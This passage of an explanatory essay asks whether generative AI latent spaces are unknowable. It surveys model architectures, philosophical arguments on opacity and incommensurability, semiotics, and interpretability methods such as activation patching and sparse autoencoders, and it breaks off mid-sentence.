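# Is the latent space of generative AI unknowable, and can semiotics interpret it?

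## What a latent space is, and what it would mean for it to be unknowable

A latent space is the set of internal numerical states from which a generative model, a program that produces images, text or sound, computes its outputs. An image generator computes a picture from a typed request instead of looking one up. It turns the request and some random numbers into long lists of other numbers, then turns those lists into coloured dots on a screen. The intermediate lists belong to the latent space. CTPwiki's *Latent space*, a media-studies reference entry, contrasts it with "pixel space", where people see AI images. Engineers choose the program's layout and training data, but an automatic procedure determines how the program computes the intermediate numbers.

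Scholars disagree about how far people can understand those numbers. Some philosophers and media theorists hold that they lie beyond human concepts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts cause its behaviour, change the numbers and record the effect on the output. Scholars of semiotics, the study of signs and how they come to mean something to someone, propose to read the outputs, or the space itself, as signs. Much of the disagreement depends on what "unknowable" means. The word can mean several different things, which are hard to tell apart without some idea of how the models work.

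### Weights, activations and a generator with two numbers

A neural network consists of layers of simple, connected units, and each connection has a number called its weight. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Training adjusts the weights little by little, over millions or billions of examples, until the network does its task well.

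After that, the weights do not change. Schaerf (2025) points out in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that a given model uses the same weights for every image it makes. But the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for one particular input, change with each input. A latent space is a space of possible activations.

A toy generator with only two latent numbers has all of these parts. Call its latent state (z1, z2), and let it paint a single blob whose brightness b and roundness r follow two rules:

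b = 2·z1 + z2

r = z1 − z2

The multipliers 2, 1, 1 and −1 are the weights. The pair (z1, z2) is the activation, which differs for each picture. The latent state (1, 2) gives b = 2·1 + 2 = 4 and r = 1 − 2 = −1, so the blob is fairly bright and rather jagged.

Each latent number affects both the blob's brightness and its roundness. Raising z1 by one adds two units of brightness and one of roundness. Raising z1 and z2 together, from (1, 2) to (2, 3), increases brightness from 4 to 7 and leaves roundness at −1. So a direction through the space can have a plain meaning even when no single coordinate does. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) describes the same thing at full scale. Researchers sort a generator's images by main colour and fit a boundary between the latent points that produce blue images and those that don't. Adding the direction across that boundary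 to any point makes its image bluer.

The same essay distinguishes a "code view" of the latent space from a "space view". In the code view, (1, 2) is a code that the generator turns into one blob. In the space view, it is a point whose neighbours, such as (1.1, 2), are blobs that nobody has painted yet.

### Where the latent space lies in four kinds of model

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, described the variational autoencoder, or VAE, as a pair of networks that learn together. An encoder takes a data point x, say a photograph, and gives a probability distribution over the codes z that could have produced it. A decoder goes the other way, from a code to a distribution over photographs. Training maximises

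E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder, p(x|z) the decoder and p(z) a standard bell curve centred on zero. The first term, an average over codes drawn from the encoder, is higher the better the decoder recovers the original. The second term, which is subtracted, measures how far the encoder's distribution differs from the bell curve. Because of this penalty, one can generate a new picture after training without the encoder, by drawing z from the bell curve and decoding it. The latent space is the space of z, the bottleneck between the two networks.

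*Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, describes the VAE as a nonlinear form of factor analysis, the statistical method that explains many measurements through a few hidden factors. The toy generator is the linear case without the noise, and statisticians would call its four weights factor loadings. The word "latent" comes from this tradition, where it means that a variable does not appear in the data. The variable can still be observed in the machine. Anyone who runs a VAE on their own computer can print z, but the printed values are difficult to interpret.

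In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the latent space is the space from which the generator's input is drawn. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) describes two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers, z, into data, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish that data from real examples. The paper calls z "input noise", while the 2017 overview, also titled *Generative Adversarial Networks*, says z comes from "a latent space". The overview adds that the generator need not be directly invertible, so a basic GAN provides no ready way to recover z from an image. In typical image GANs, according to Schaerf, z consists of about 512 numbers, which determine the whole image apart from some randomness.

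Diffusion models make it much harder to say where the latent space is. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, over 25 to 1,000 steps, until an image is left. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved this process from pixels to a compressed form of the image. An autoencoder first turns each image into a smaller grid, the diffusion model learns to remove noise from such grids, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. The Stable Diffusion image generators are based on this work.

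People often mean this grid when they speak of the latent space of such a model. In an example from the blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each holds 196,608 numbers, while a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 8 values each holds 8,192, which is 24 times fewer. Such a grid is not very mysterious. Displayed as colours, Stable Diffusion's grids look like noisy, low-resolution pictures with distorted colours, and a viewer can mostly tell which animal they show. The post calls them "advanced pixels".

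Schaerf's other candidates are the starting noise, the encoded text prompt, and the inner layers of the network that predicts the noise. Of the inner layers, researchers usually choose the bottleneck of the U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it again. They call this bottleneck the h-space. It usually holds 1280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers, about 160 times as many as a typical GAN's latent space, and the network computes a new set at every step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the h-space holds most of an image's high-level content (adding one vector puts a smile on a face) but does not completely specify the image. Shortcuts in the U-Net carry information around the bottleneck.

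Schaerf reports an experiment that shows this scattering. It generates two images in parallel and inserts the activations from one into the generation of the other, one layer at a time. No single layer determined the whole image. Some layers governed layout, others content, and others colour and surface detail, and the positions of these layers varied between models. The most important layers were late in the shrinking half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL. Some newer diffusion models have no U-Net, and for these *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) treats the middle and deep self-attention layers as the counterpart of the h-space.

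Language models mostly use the transformer, an architecture with no comparable bottleneck. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and revises the vectors layer by layer. It does this through attention, which adds information from other tokens to each vector in proportion to their relevance. Attention can, in Millière and Buckner's example, link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's latent space as the whole family of these vectors, called hidden states. As the model processes a text, it produces a sequence of hidden states and converts the last ones into probabilities for the next token.

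"Latent space" has a strict sense, the bottleneck through which everything passes, and a broad sense, the activations of any layer. Schaerf draws this distinction and argues that media theory took its picture of the latent space from GANs and VAEs, which fit the strict sense, and applied it to diffusion models, which don't. This argument seems right, and it also applies to claims that the latent space is unknowable. Legibility also varies between architectures. In StyleGAN, a GAN, similarities between colours in the latent space match those in human colour perception, but in the diffusion models Schaerf discusses they do not.

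### Opacity

Philosophers of science had terms for this kind of problem before generative AI. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so the toy generator is opaque to a reader who has not seen its two rules and stops being opaque once they have. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

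Humphreys then defines a stronger notion. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if, given their nature, they cannot know all of its relevant elements. Humphreys holds that computer simulations are opaque to humans in this stronger way, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

What we cannot know "in practice" may not be "impossible, given our nature" to know. Humphreys grants that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer. If better mathematics could remove the opacity, it does not seem to be a fixed feature of human nature, or at least not only that. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone looking for shorter descriptions of what a network does. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro proposes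 that opacity comes in degrees, which suits neural networks better than a yes-or-no classification.

A run of only 25 steps, with 81,920 numbers in the h-space at each step, produces about two million numbers in that one layer. Nobody will read them one by one, and it is not clear that anybody needs to. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that records how every molecule in a glass of water moves. The record would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. A person can therefore have complete data and still not learn what they wanted to know. But people measured the temperature of water long before anyone could follow a molecule, so the example also shows that they can learn such things without complete data.

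In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) applies the notion to large language models. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and Schliesser doubts that they can always do so afterwards. Investigators of an aircraft crash have a flight recorder, but when a language model goes wrong, one may not be able to say with confidence which prompts or internal states caused the unexpected output. Replying to a reader, Schliesser does not rule out that the internal steps will become easier to audit. An opaque system can still be useful. In an earlier post, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, Schliesser (2026) recalls that physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on repeated random sampling, even where these were inscrutable in practice.

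People can also fail to understand a model for ordinary reasons. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020) takes up the information scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between three kinds of opacity. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, a person may lack the technical training to read it, or mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions may not match reasoning on a human scale. Secrecy has a political or legal remedy, and education can supply the training, but neither disclosure nor education does much about the mismatch. Rombach and colleagues published their trained models for anyone to download, and an expert with the full set of weights still faces two million numbers per picture. An argument that a latent space is unknowable by its nature therefore has to rest on the mismatch.

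### Four things "unknowable" can mean

In its strongest sense, "unknowable" could mean that no causal path joins the latent state to the output. This is false for the toy generator, where changing z1 from 1 to 2 while z2 stays at 2 moves b from 4 to 6 and r from −1 to 0. It is also false for full-sized models if the latent state includes all the activations, because the program computes the output from them alone. But it can be true of a particular candidate for the latent space. Many diffusion models encode the prompt with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and CLIP stores its summary of the whole prompt at a marker that ends the text. Schaerf finds that this summary, which is CLIP's own latent space, has no relevance to the final image. Schliesser's worry about failed language models is instead that a path exists but investigators may not find it.

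A more careful sceptic accepts the causal path but denies that human concepts can express it. Fazi argues for a position of this kind under the name of incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between two systems of representation. Yu and colleagues, who write as engineers, likewise call latent space "machine-native" and observe that its individual dimensions have no straightforward counterpart in human terms. That observation alone is weak support for the sceptic. The toy generator's z1 has no English name either, but we can say that a step along it adds two units of brightness and one of roundness. The sceptic would have to show that human concepts still fail when people look at directions and combinations instead of single coordinates, and allow themselves new words.

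Or several causal accounts may fit the evidence equally well. Suppose an observer sees only the toy generator's blobs. They might conclude that it stores brightness and roundness directly and copies them out, and no blob would prove them wrong. What is missing is identifiability, the statisticians' term for when the evidence singles out one explanation, up to differences that do not matter. The observer can understand each account but cannot tell which is true. Looking inside the toy generator would settle the question. Whether looking inside a real network would do the same is a question about evidence, which a new vocabulary would not answer.

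Finally, someone could know exactly how an output was caused and still not know what it means. The latent state (3, 0) gives b = 6 and r = 3, a bright round disc. The two rules fully explain how the disc was produced, but they do not determine whether it is a moon, a coin or a full stop. That depends on who is looking, what they are used to and what surrounds the disc. A person who calls the latent space unknowable for this reason can accept the engineer's equations, and more equations would not tell them what the disc means.

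The same evidence can therefore refute one claim and be irrelevant to another. Seeing the blob brighten when z1 is turned up refutes the claim that there is no causal path, but it doesn't explain why the disc looks like a moon to someone.

### Signs, after Saussure and Peirce

Semiotics grew from two largely separate sources. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures came out after his death as the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), described a sign as the union of a signifier and a signified. The signifier is the form, such as the sound pattern of the word "tree", and the signified is the concept that goes with it. Convention links the two, so French speakers can use "arbre" just as well for the same concept.

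Saussure added that a sign gets its value from its differences from other signs in the same system. French uses "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat. "Sheep" therefore has a narrower range than "mouton", even when both words refer to the same animal. Studying "sheep" alone cannot reveal this value. The idea is appealing for latent spaces because a point such as (1, 2) tells us little until we compare it with another, such as (2, 3).

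The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described signs using three terms. A sign stands for an object by way of an interpretant, the effect or further sign through which someone understands it. If a walker sees smoke over a forest, the smoke is a sign and the fire is its object. The walker's thought "something is burning" is an interpretant, and so is the walker's turning back. An interpretant can also serve as a sign, as when a second walker sees the first one hurry past and draws a conclusion. Saussure's pair of signifier and signified has no separate term for the fire or the walker.

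Peirce also sorted signs by how they relate to their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a portrait resembles the sitter. An index has a real connection with its object, as smoke has with fire, whether or not the two look alike. A symbol depends on a habit or rule, as most words do. One thing can be all three. The toy generator's bright disc is an index of the state (3, 0) because that state produced it. It is an icon of the moon for a viewer who sees the likeness. If a family hangs a printed copy on a child's door at eight every evening, it becomes a symbol for bedtime.

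## The case that human concepts cannot capture the latent space

M. Beatrice Fazi, who teaches digital humanities at the University of Sussex, has given the fullest philosophical argument that human concepts do not fit what a neural network computes. She accepts that the network is a causal mechanism. Her argument is about abstraction, which is what a mind or a machine keeps from data when it generalises.

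### A handwritten zero

Fazi's premise is that deep networks form their own abstractions. One of her examples is a program that learns to recognise a handwritten zero from thousands of scans. A person might describe a zero as an upright oval, but the program detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels, in the form of grids of numbers. Fazi holds that no human would or could have picked out those patterns. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is a more extreme case because DeepMind trained it only on games against itself, so even its examples did not come from people.

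Fazi adds that these abstractions work without any human counterpart. She draws on the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described two cultures of modelling. Traditional statisticians want to understand how nature turns inputs into outputs, while scientists who use machine learning want accurate predictions and are content to leave nature's mechanism unknown. On Fazi's reading, a machine-learning model is itself a black box and does not open nature's. AlphaGo Zero, for example, can win without anyone describing how it represents the board.

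Explanation requires such a description. Someone who asks why AlphaGo Zero chose a move could receive a complete list of its weighted connections and learn very little. They want the program's abstractions in a form that a human mind can use. Fazi therefore treats explainability as a problem of representation and communication. She argues that communication requires shared experience, and that humans and computers have none. She concludes that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

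The example of the zero is not enough to prove Fazi's point. People describe a zero as "an upright oval" once they have recognised it, but this does not describe how their own visual system processed the light, which they cannot report. Fazi is comparing a human's description with a machine's mechanism, and those would differ even if the human and machine mechanisms were alike.

The appeal to shared experience also needs more support, since meteorologists explain hurricanes without sharing any experience with them. Fazi could answer that a hurricane forms no abstractions, so it has nothing to communicate. But her argument would then depend on treating a network's internal states as something like thoughts. An engineer who treats them as parts of a mechanism can ask why explaining them should require communication.

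### Translation and interpretation

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. The side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, meaning that no length fits a whole number of times into both. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, which cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Greek geometers still knew a good deal about the diagonal. They could prove that the square built on it has exactly twice the area of the original, and fractions such as 7/5, 17/12 and 41/29 come closer and closer to its length.

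Fazi takes the term "incommensurable" from Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, philosophers who applied it in 1962 to successive scientific theories. One of Kuhn's examples was phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. No single word of modern chemistry can replace "phlogiston" wherever it occurs, so nobody can translate the old texts term by term. But a historian can learn how those chemists used the word and teach it to students. Kuhn called this "interpretation" and distinguished it from translation. Fazi adopts the distinction, holding that people can make an incommensurable term intelligible even though their own language has no equivalent for it.

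On her own account, then, the latent space need not be unintelligible. She objects to the assumption that explaining a network means translating it, which she finds in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme aimed to combine interpretable models with interfaces that explain them to users. She ends by leaving it to future research whether enough attention to the machine's own operations could produce a "shared account of a useful, successful explanation". She warns that opening the black box may reveal that "there is nothing to translate or to render", because a human representation of its contents was never possible.

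Only that last thought would make the latent space unknowable, and Fazi does not hold to it consistently. In several places she writes that humans cannot represent these abstractions "at present", which leaves room for new concepts, just as people had no concept of voltage until they studied electricity. Elsewhere she writes that humans could not have formed the abstractions. Even if that is true, people may be able to understand a pattern they would never have found unaided.

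The idea is a little older than Fazi's article. An essay that the journal Glass Bead excerpted from the 2017 book *Long Short Term Memory* suggested that a network's operations might be unintelligible to human reason. The version of the essay at HfG Karlsruhe, a German school of art and design, cautions that vocabularies often fail to match word for word, and that translating "umami" may take an analogy, but that this alone is no reason for relativism. The claim of incommensurability is stronger because it concerns whole acts of reasoning in different languages. A sceptic about latent space would have to show that its contents are harder to learn than umami or phlogiston, and neither Fazi nor the essay does so.

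### One world or three

Fazi later turned to large language models in a 2024 article. She granted that these models have no access to the things their words refer to, but argued that a model builds a reality of its own from word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and the relations between them. A model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it will not connect either word with childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

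*A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (Fazi, 2025) takes the word "transcendental" from Immanuel Kant, who used it for the conditions that make experience possible. One of these is synthesis, the combining of many representations into a whole. Fazi argues that language models also perform a synthesis, whose unity is structural and requires no self, and calls the result "a representational world within". *Beyond Human* described the machine's abstractions as foreign to us. The later paper adds that they form a coherent whole, and that an output is true relative to the model if it fits that whole.

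In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the media theorist Denson objects with an argument that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1974. Davidson argued against the idea that different peoples or periods might have wholly different conceptual schemes, or ways of dividing up the world. A scheme goes with a language, so people with a wholly different scheme would have a language we could not translate at all. But then we would have no reason to think it was a language. If we could translate most of it, we would share most of the scheme, and we could notice local differences only against that shared background.

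Denson applies this to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Suppose a model writes that Lisbon is the capital of Spain. Readers can call this an error only if they take "Lisbon" and "Spain" to mean the familiar city and country. Readers do take the words that way, and most of what models write makes sense to them. Denson concludes that the outputs refer imperfectly, through the people who wrote the training texts, to the one world that people live in.

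Fazi replies that Davidson misrepresented Kuhn, who came to see incommensurability as local, limited to particular groups of related terms. She says that comparing human and machine representations is difficult but possible, and that she never denied this. A hallucination is an error only for the human reader, since the model is continuing a text in the most probable way, as it always does. Humans and models exchange tokens without necessarily exchanging meanings. Fazi therefore counts three worlds instead of Denson's one: the humans', the machines' and a shared one that has yet to be built, as it would have to be between people and visiting aliens.

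The appeal to local incommensurability answers Davidson, but it weakens her original argument. If only some groups of terms resist translation, we need a way to identify them. The lack of shared experience does not provide one, because it affects every term equally.

Davidson's argument does not settle the matter for the latent space either, since it is about language and the latent space consists of numbers. Denson writes that there is no translation between a model's vectors and human words, but he does not consider this a failure of translation, because he has no reason to think that the computer uses the vectors as a language. He does not expect a brain's electrochemical activity to be proficient in a language either. This seems a better point than the one about hallucinations, and it raises a difficulty for Fazi. If the activations amount to a language, Davidson's argument suggests that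 people could translate much of it. If they are only a mechanism, nobody can translate them, but that need not prevent people from understanding them, just as physiologists know a good deal about the liver without translating it.

Fazi might take a middle position, since a map represents things without being a language. It would then matter what the model's states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, propose two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful to the system. A language model might meet both. For example, people who had seen the sea wrote about it, and training may favour a state that tracks what they wrote because it improves the model's predictions.

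If that is right, the "world within" is partly about the world outside, as Denson thinks. Human concepts might still not match it, because the same events can be understood through different concepts, as when some chemists explained burning with phlogiston and others with oxygen.

### Spaces that nobody can picture

Other media theorists base their argument on the limits of imagination. Somaini (2024), in *A Questionnaire on Art and Machine Learning*, calls the latent space of an image generator "unperceivable" and "unimaginable", and says nobody can visualise it because it has so many dimensions. In his description, training turns vast numbers of images and texts into vectors, compresses them, and places those that often occur together close to one another. A prompt then points to a region of the space.

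Somaini's theory is mainly about culture and power. Michel Foucault held that each historical period sets conditions on what people can see and say. Somaini expects the competing latent spaces of AI models to set more and more of these conditions, because whoever controls such a space can make some images easy to produce and others nearly impossible. In the Kunstkritikk interview *What Is an Image?*, he adds that compression filters out whatever was marginal in the training data. Latent spaces thus continue the exclusions of older archives, but through mathematics and without anyone intending it.

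None of this requires the latent space to be unknowable. Somaini calls its inner workings "radically inaccessible" but adds "at least for now", and he gives no argument that they must stay that way. In the interview, he says he wants scholars to make latent spaces "more interpretable", in dialogue with computer scientists. One of his examples shows people learning about latent spaces. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst found that common image models had reduced Herndon to her red hair and blunt-cut bangs. They then trained a model that let museum visitors exaggerate the cliché.

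Other writers use nearly the same adjectives and also continue to study latent space. Harvard GSAS's *What Finnegans Wake Teaches Us About AI* calls latent spaces "basically invisible and unimaginable to humans", then explains why it is important to study them. Antikythera's *Latent Spacecraft* describes an "unobservable and unimaginable" space and proposes treating it as a kind of architecture, with parts that people can name and test.

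Somaini's description is also precise enough to be partly wrong. Schaerf, who calls it a "folk theory", finds four assumptions in it:

- Density: every point in the space gives a sensible image.
- Smoothness: neighbouring points give similar images.
- Organisation: distances in the space match the likenesses that people see.
- Relevance: changing the point changes the output.

Schaerf then checks these against the candidate spaces in diffusion models. The starting noise is dense but unorganised, and it affects only the image's composition. The text encodings are fairly dense and smooth, but a point between the encodings for "a dog" and an astronomer riding a horse produces an image of a room's interior. These findings would have been impossible if the space were closed to human knowledge.

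Somaini's picture also raises a difficulty for Fazi, because training places human words in the space too. The publisher of Impett and Offert's *Vector Media* (2026) describes vector space as "a universal space of commensurability", since neural networks turn every medium into vectors. A caption and a photograph can then be a measurable distance apart. The measure is the machine's, so this does not refute Fazi, but it gives people a place to start because they know what the caption means.

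*Metaphysics of the Latent World* (2025), a paper on PhilArchive, goes further than Somaini and calls the opacity of the black box "an essential property" of deep learning. Its reason is that such systems put high-dimensional correlation before human-readable causation. This confuses what a model has learned about the world with how it computes. Suppose a model has learned that drownings rise with ice-cream sales but has learned nothing about hot weather. This model captures only a correlation, but its whole computation may be one multiplication, which anyone can follow. Any essential opacity would therefore have to come from the high dimensionality, and without an argument that it does, the claim is only an assertion. The paper also ends by calling for a "cartography" of latent reality, which would make little sense if latent reality were unknowable.

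A space is not unknowable just because it has many dimensions. Physicists describe a gas by giving each molecule three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the state of a litre of air is a point in a space of more than 10²³ dimensions. Nobody can picture this space, but Liouville's theorem, a basic result of mechanics, shows that any region of possible states of an isolated gas keeps exactly the same volume as it moves, however much its shape changes. The quantum states of a hydrogen atom form a space with infinitely many dimensions, and physicists can calculate the wavelengths of the light it emits to many decimal places.

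The h-space of a diffusion model is open to the same kind of reasoning. Take two directions in a space of n dimensions, and choose each coordinate of each direction by tossing a coin, with heads for +1 and tails for −1. To get the cosine of the angle between them, multiply the matching coordinates, add up the n products and divide by n. Each product is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the sum typically lies about √n from zero. The cosine is therefore typically about

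√n / n = 1/√n

The root-mean-square cosine of the angle between two random directions is 0.58 in three dimensions and about 0.0035 in the 81,920 dimensions of the h-space, so two random directions there are typically within about a fifth of a degree of a right angle. Nobody would guess this from a mental picture, but it can be proved in a few lines.

People can also know things that they cannot sense. *Latent Spaces* (2023) cites an essay by the physicist Freeman Dyson, which describes Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as a picture of the world in two layers. The first is an abstract layer of electric and magnetic fields, which people cannot sense but know through equations. The second consists of things they can measure directly, such as currents and forces.

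The comparison with physics is limited because physicists chose the axes of their space of gases and so know that a certain axis stands for, say, the height of a certain molecule, whereas nobody chose the axes of the h-space. Geometry gives the distances and angles in the h-space, but not what a direction corresponds to in a picture. The mismatch of scale that Burrell described therefore remains, but it is a problem of finding concepts, and our inability to imagine 81,920 dimensions does not show that there are no concepts to find.

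### Too many causes, and the absolutely incognizable

Two objections to the idea that latent space is unknowable come from within the humanities. One is from the artist Grégory Chatonsky, who trained Stable Diffusion on thousands of archive photographs of Le Havre to picture a history the city never had. In *L'espace latent et la causalité / Latent Space and Causality*, he denies that images appear without antecedents and calls latent space "massively, almost monstrously causal". The weights determine each step towards an image, and billions of training examples determined the weights. People selected those examples, within an economy that also builds the data centres.

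Chatonsky argues that the hierarchy among Aristotle's four causes breaks down. Aristotle explained a made thing by its matter, its form, its purpose and its maker. An architect, for example, brings wood and plan together to make somewhere to live. An artist who writes a prompt no longer holds the causes together in this way. They set a direction without knowing where it leads, look at what comes back and decide when to stop, so the purpose of the work takes shape afterwards, through selection. Chatonsky calls the artist the "first looker" at the work.

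This is a good answer to the view that latent space has no causal connection with the image, but Fazi and Somaini do not hold that view. It also makes the causes look harder to trace. Chatonsky writes that every pixel carries the trace of countless earlier images and that nobody can attribute it to any one of them. A black box lies between the prompt and the image, and the artist does not pass through it. This describes the artist's position better than the engineer's, since researchers do look inside the box when they draw attribution graphs (diagrams of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt).

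The other objection, from Peirce, is to the very idea of something unknowable. In *Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man* (1868), Peirce argued that a sign can have no meaning if, by definition, it stands for something absolutely incognizable, meaning something nobody could ever know in any way. He reasoned that we form all our concepts by abstracting from what we have met in experience and combining the results. Nothing absolutely incognizable occurs in experience, so we have no concept of it, and a word for it would mean nothing.

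One could reply that we form the concept "unknowable" by combining "not" with "knowable". Peirce anticipated this reply and answered that "not" is not a concept by itself. His answer is not very convincing, because we seem to understand the phrase "an event that left no trace" well enough, although nobody could ever learn of a particular one.

A more modest version of the objection does apply to latent space. People who call it unknowable also describe how many dimensions it has, how training compresses data into it and which things lie close together there, so they evidently have a conception of it. This resembles Davidson's point that we could not recognise a conceptual scheme if we understood nothing of it.

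Peirce's argument does not count against the claim that people cannot yet describe what a network represents. He allowed for things that are unknown but knowable, and Fazi's "at present" and Somaini's "at least for now" place the latent space in that category. Nor does his argument quite refute Humphreys's essential opacity, because some other kind of mind could understand a process that humans cannot.

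Peirce also considered general statements, such as "all ruminants are cloven-hoofed". Nobody can examine every ruminant, but we can still learn by induction that the statement is probably true. Likewise, nobody can check every picture a model could make, but people can try one direction on many pictures and see whether it has the same effect each time.

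## The case that internal states can be traced by intervening on them

Trying one direction on many pictures is an experiment, and neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers can stop a network partway through a computation, overwrite any number, resume it and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. They can also repeat the unaltered run exactly, which biologists can't do with an animal. They can therefore test causes directly instead of guessing at them from correlations. The hard parts are choosing which numbers to change, since most single numbers have no clear meaning, and working out how much of the computation a successful experiment has explained.

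### Replacing one state and running on

In the toy generator, suppose we copy z1 = 3 from the run with latent state (3, 0) into the run with (1, 2). The state becomes (3, 2), and the blob's brightness rises from 4 to 8 and its roundness from −1 to 1. We changed nothing else, so z1 caused the difference. The brightness is higher than the 6 in the first run because z2 also adds to brightness and is larger in the second run, so an intervention measures what a state does in a particular setting.

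Removing a state from a run tests whether it was necessary for that run's output. Inserting it into a run that would have produced something else tests whether it is sufficient for the original output. Both results depend on everything else in the run. If two people carry a table that either could carry alone, neither is necessary, although both are lifting. A network may likewise have a second route to the same output, so a removal that changes nothing does not prove that the state contributed nothing.

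A state can also be present without affecting the output in question. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a language model answered a question about the colour of grass. Features are directions or components in a model's activations that researchers treat as units of what it represents, and both of these seemed to stand for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect on it. The second was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Someone who looked only at when the two features were active would have missed this difference.

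### Patching one prompt

Activation patching is the most direct form of intervention. Researchers take an activation from one run and put it in the same place in another. Suppose a language model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". To find out where the information about the city matters, one can proceed like this:

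1. Run the Oakland prompt and save the activation at the word "Oakland" in, say, layer 10.
2. Run the Dallas prompt and record how strongly the model favours "Austin" over "Sacramento".
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at "Dallas" in layer 10 overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the scores for the two capitals with those from the untouched runs.

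Let d be the model's raw score for "Sacramento" minus its raw score for "Austin". A common way to express the result is

effect = (d_patched − d_Dallas) / (d_Oakland − d_Dallas)

An effect of 0 means the patch left the answer's score unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved the score from the Dallas value to the Oakland value. For example, if the score were −6 for Dallas, 6 for Oakland and 3 after the patch, the effect would be 9/12, or 0.75. Repeating the patch at every layer and word shows where in the network the city affects the answer.

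The map shows little about what the activation contains, because the saved activation carries everything the model has computed about Oakland by layer 10, which may include its state, its spelling and its baseball teams. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a narrower change in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, using a "lens", a tool for finding the words associated with an internal state. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" is among the lens's top five words from layer 6, while the top word is still "Dallas". At the end of the prompt, "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento". The same replacement elsewhere makes it name only a state, so the timing and place of a change can matter as much as its content.

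### Splitting activations into features

To swap Texas for California, researchers have to separate the representation of Texas from everything else in the activation. They often can't do this by picking out single neurons, the units of the network, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

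A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, one per feature. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, and the feature values fᵢ are never negative. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets how strong this second penalty is.

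For example, suppose a two-number activation x is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild x exactly from 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1), or from 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. If λ is 0.1, the best value for that direction is 4.95 rather than 5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the small error. The method therefore deliberately gives up some accuracy for simplicity, and the leftover error becomes important later.

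A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in a model, but not how the model computes the next activation from it. A transcoder helps describe that computation because researchers train it to imitate a part of the network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Transformers contain MLPs as well as attention, and the MLPs process the information at each word. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using features that are mostly zero, as in a sparse autoencoder.

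Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

where a(k) is the list of feature values at layer k and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. Training minimises

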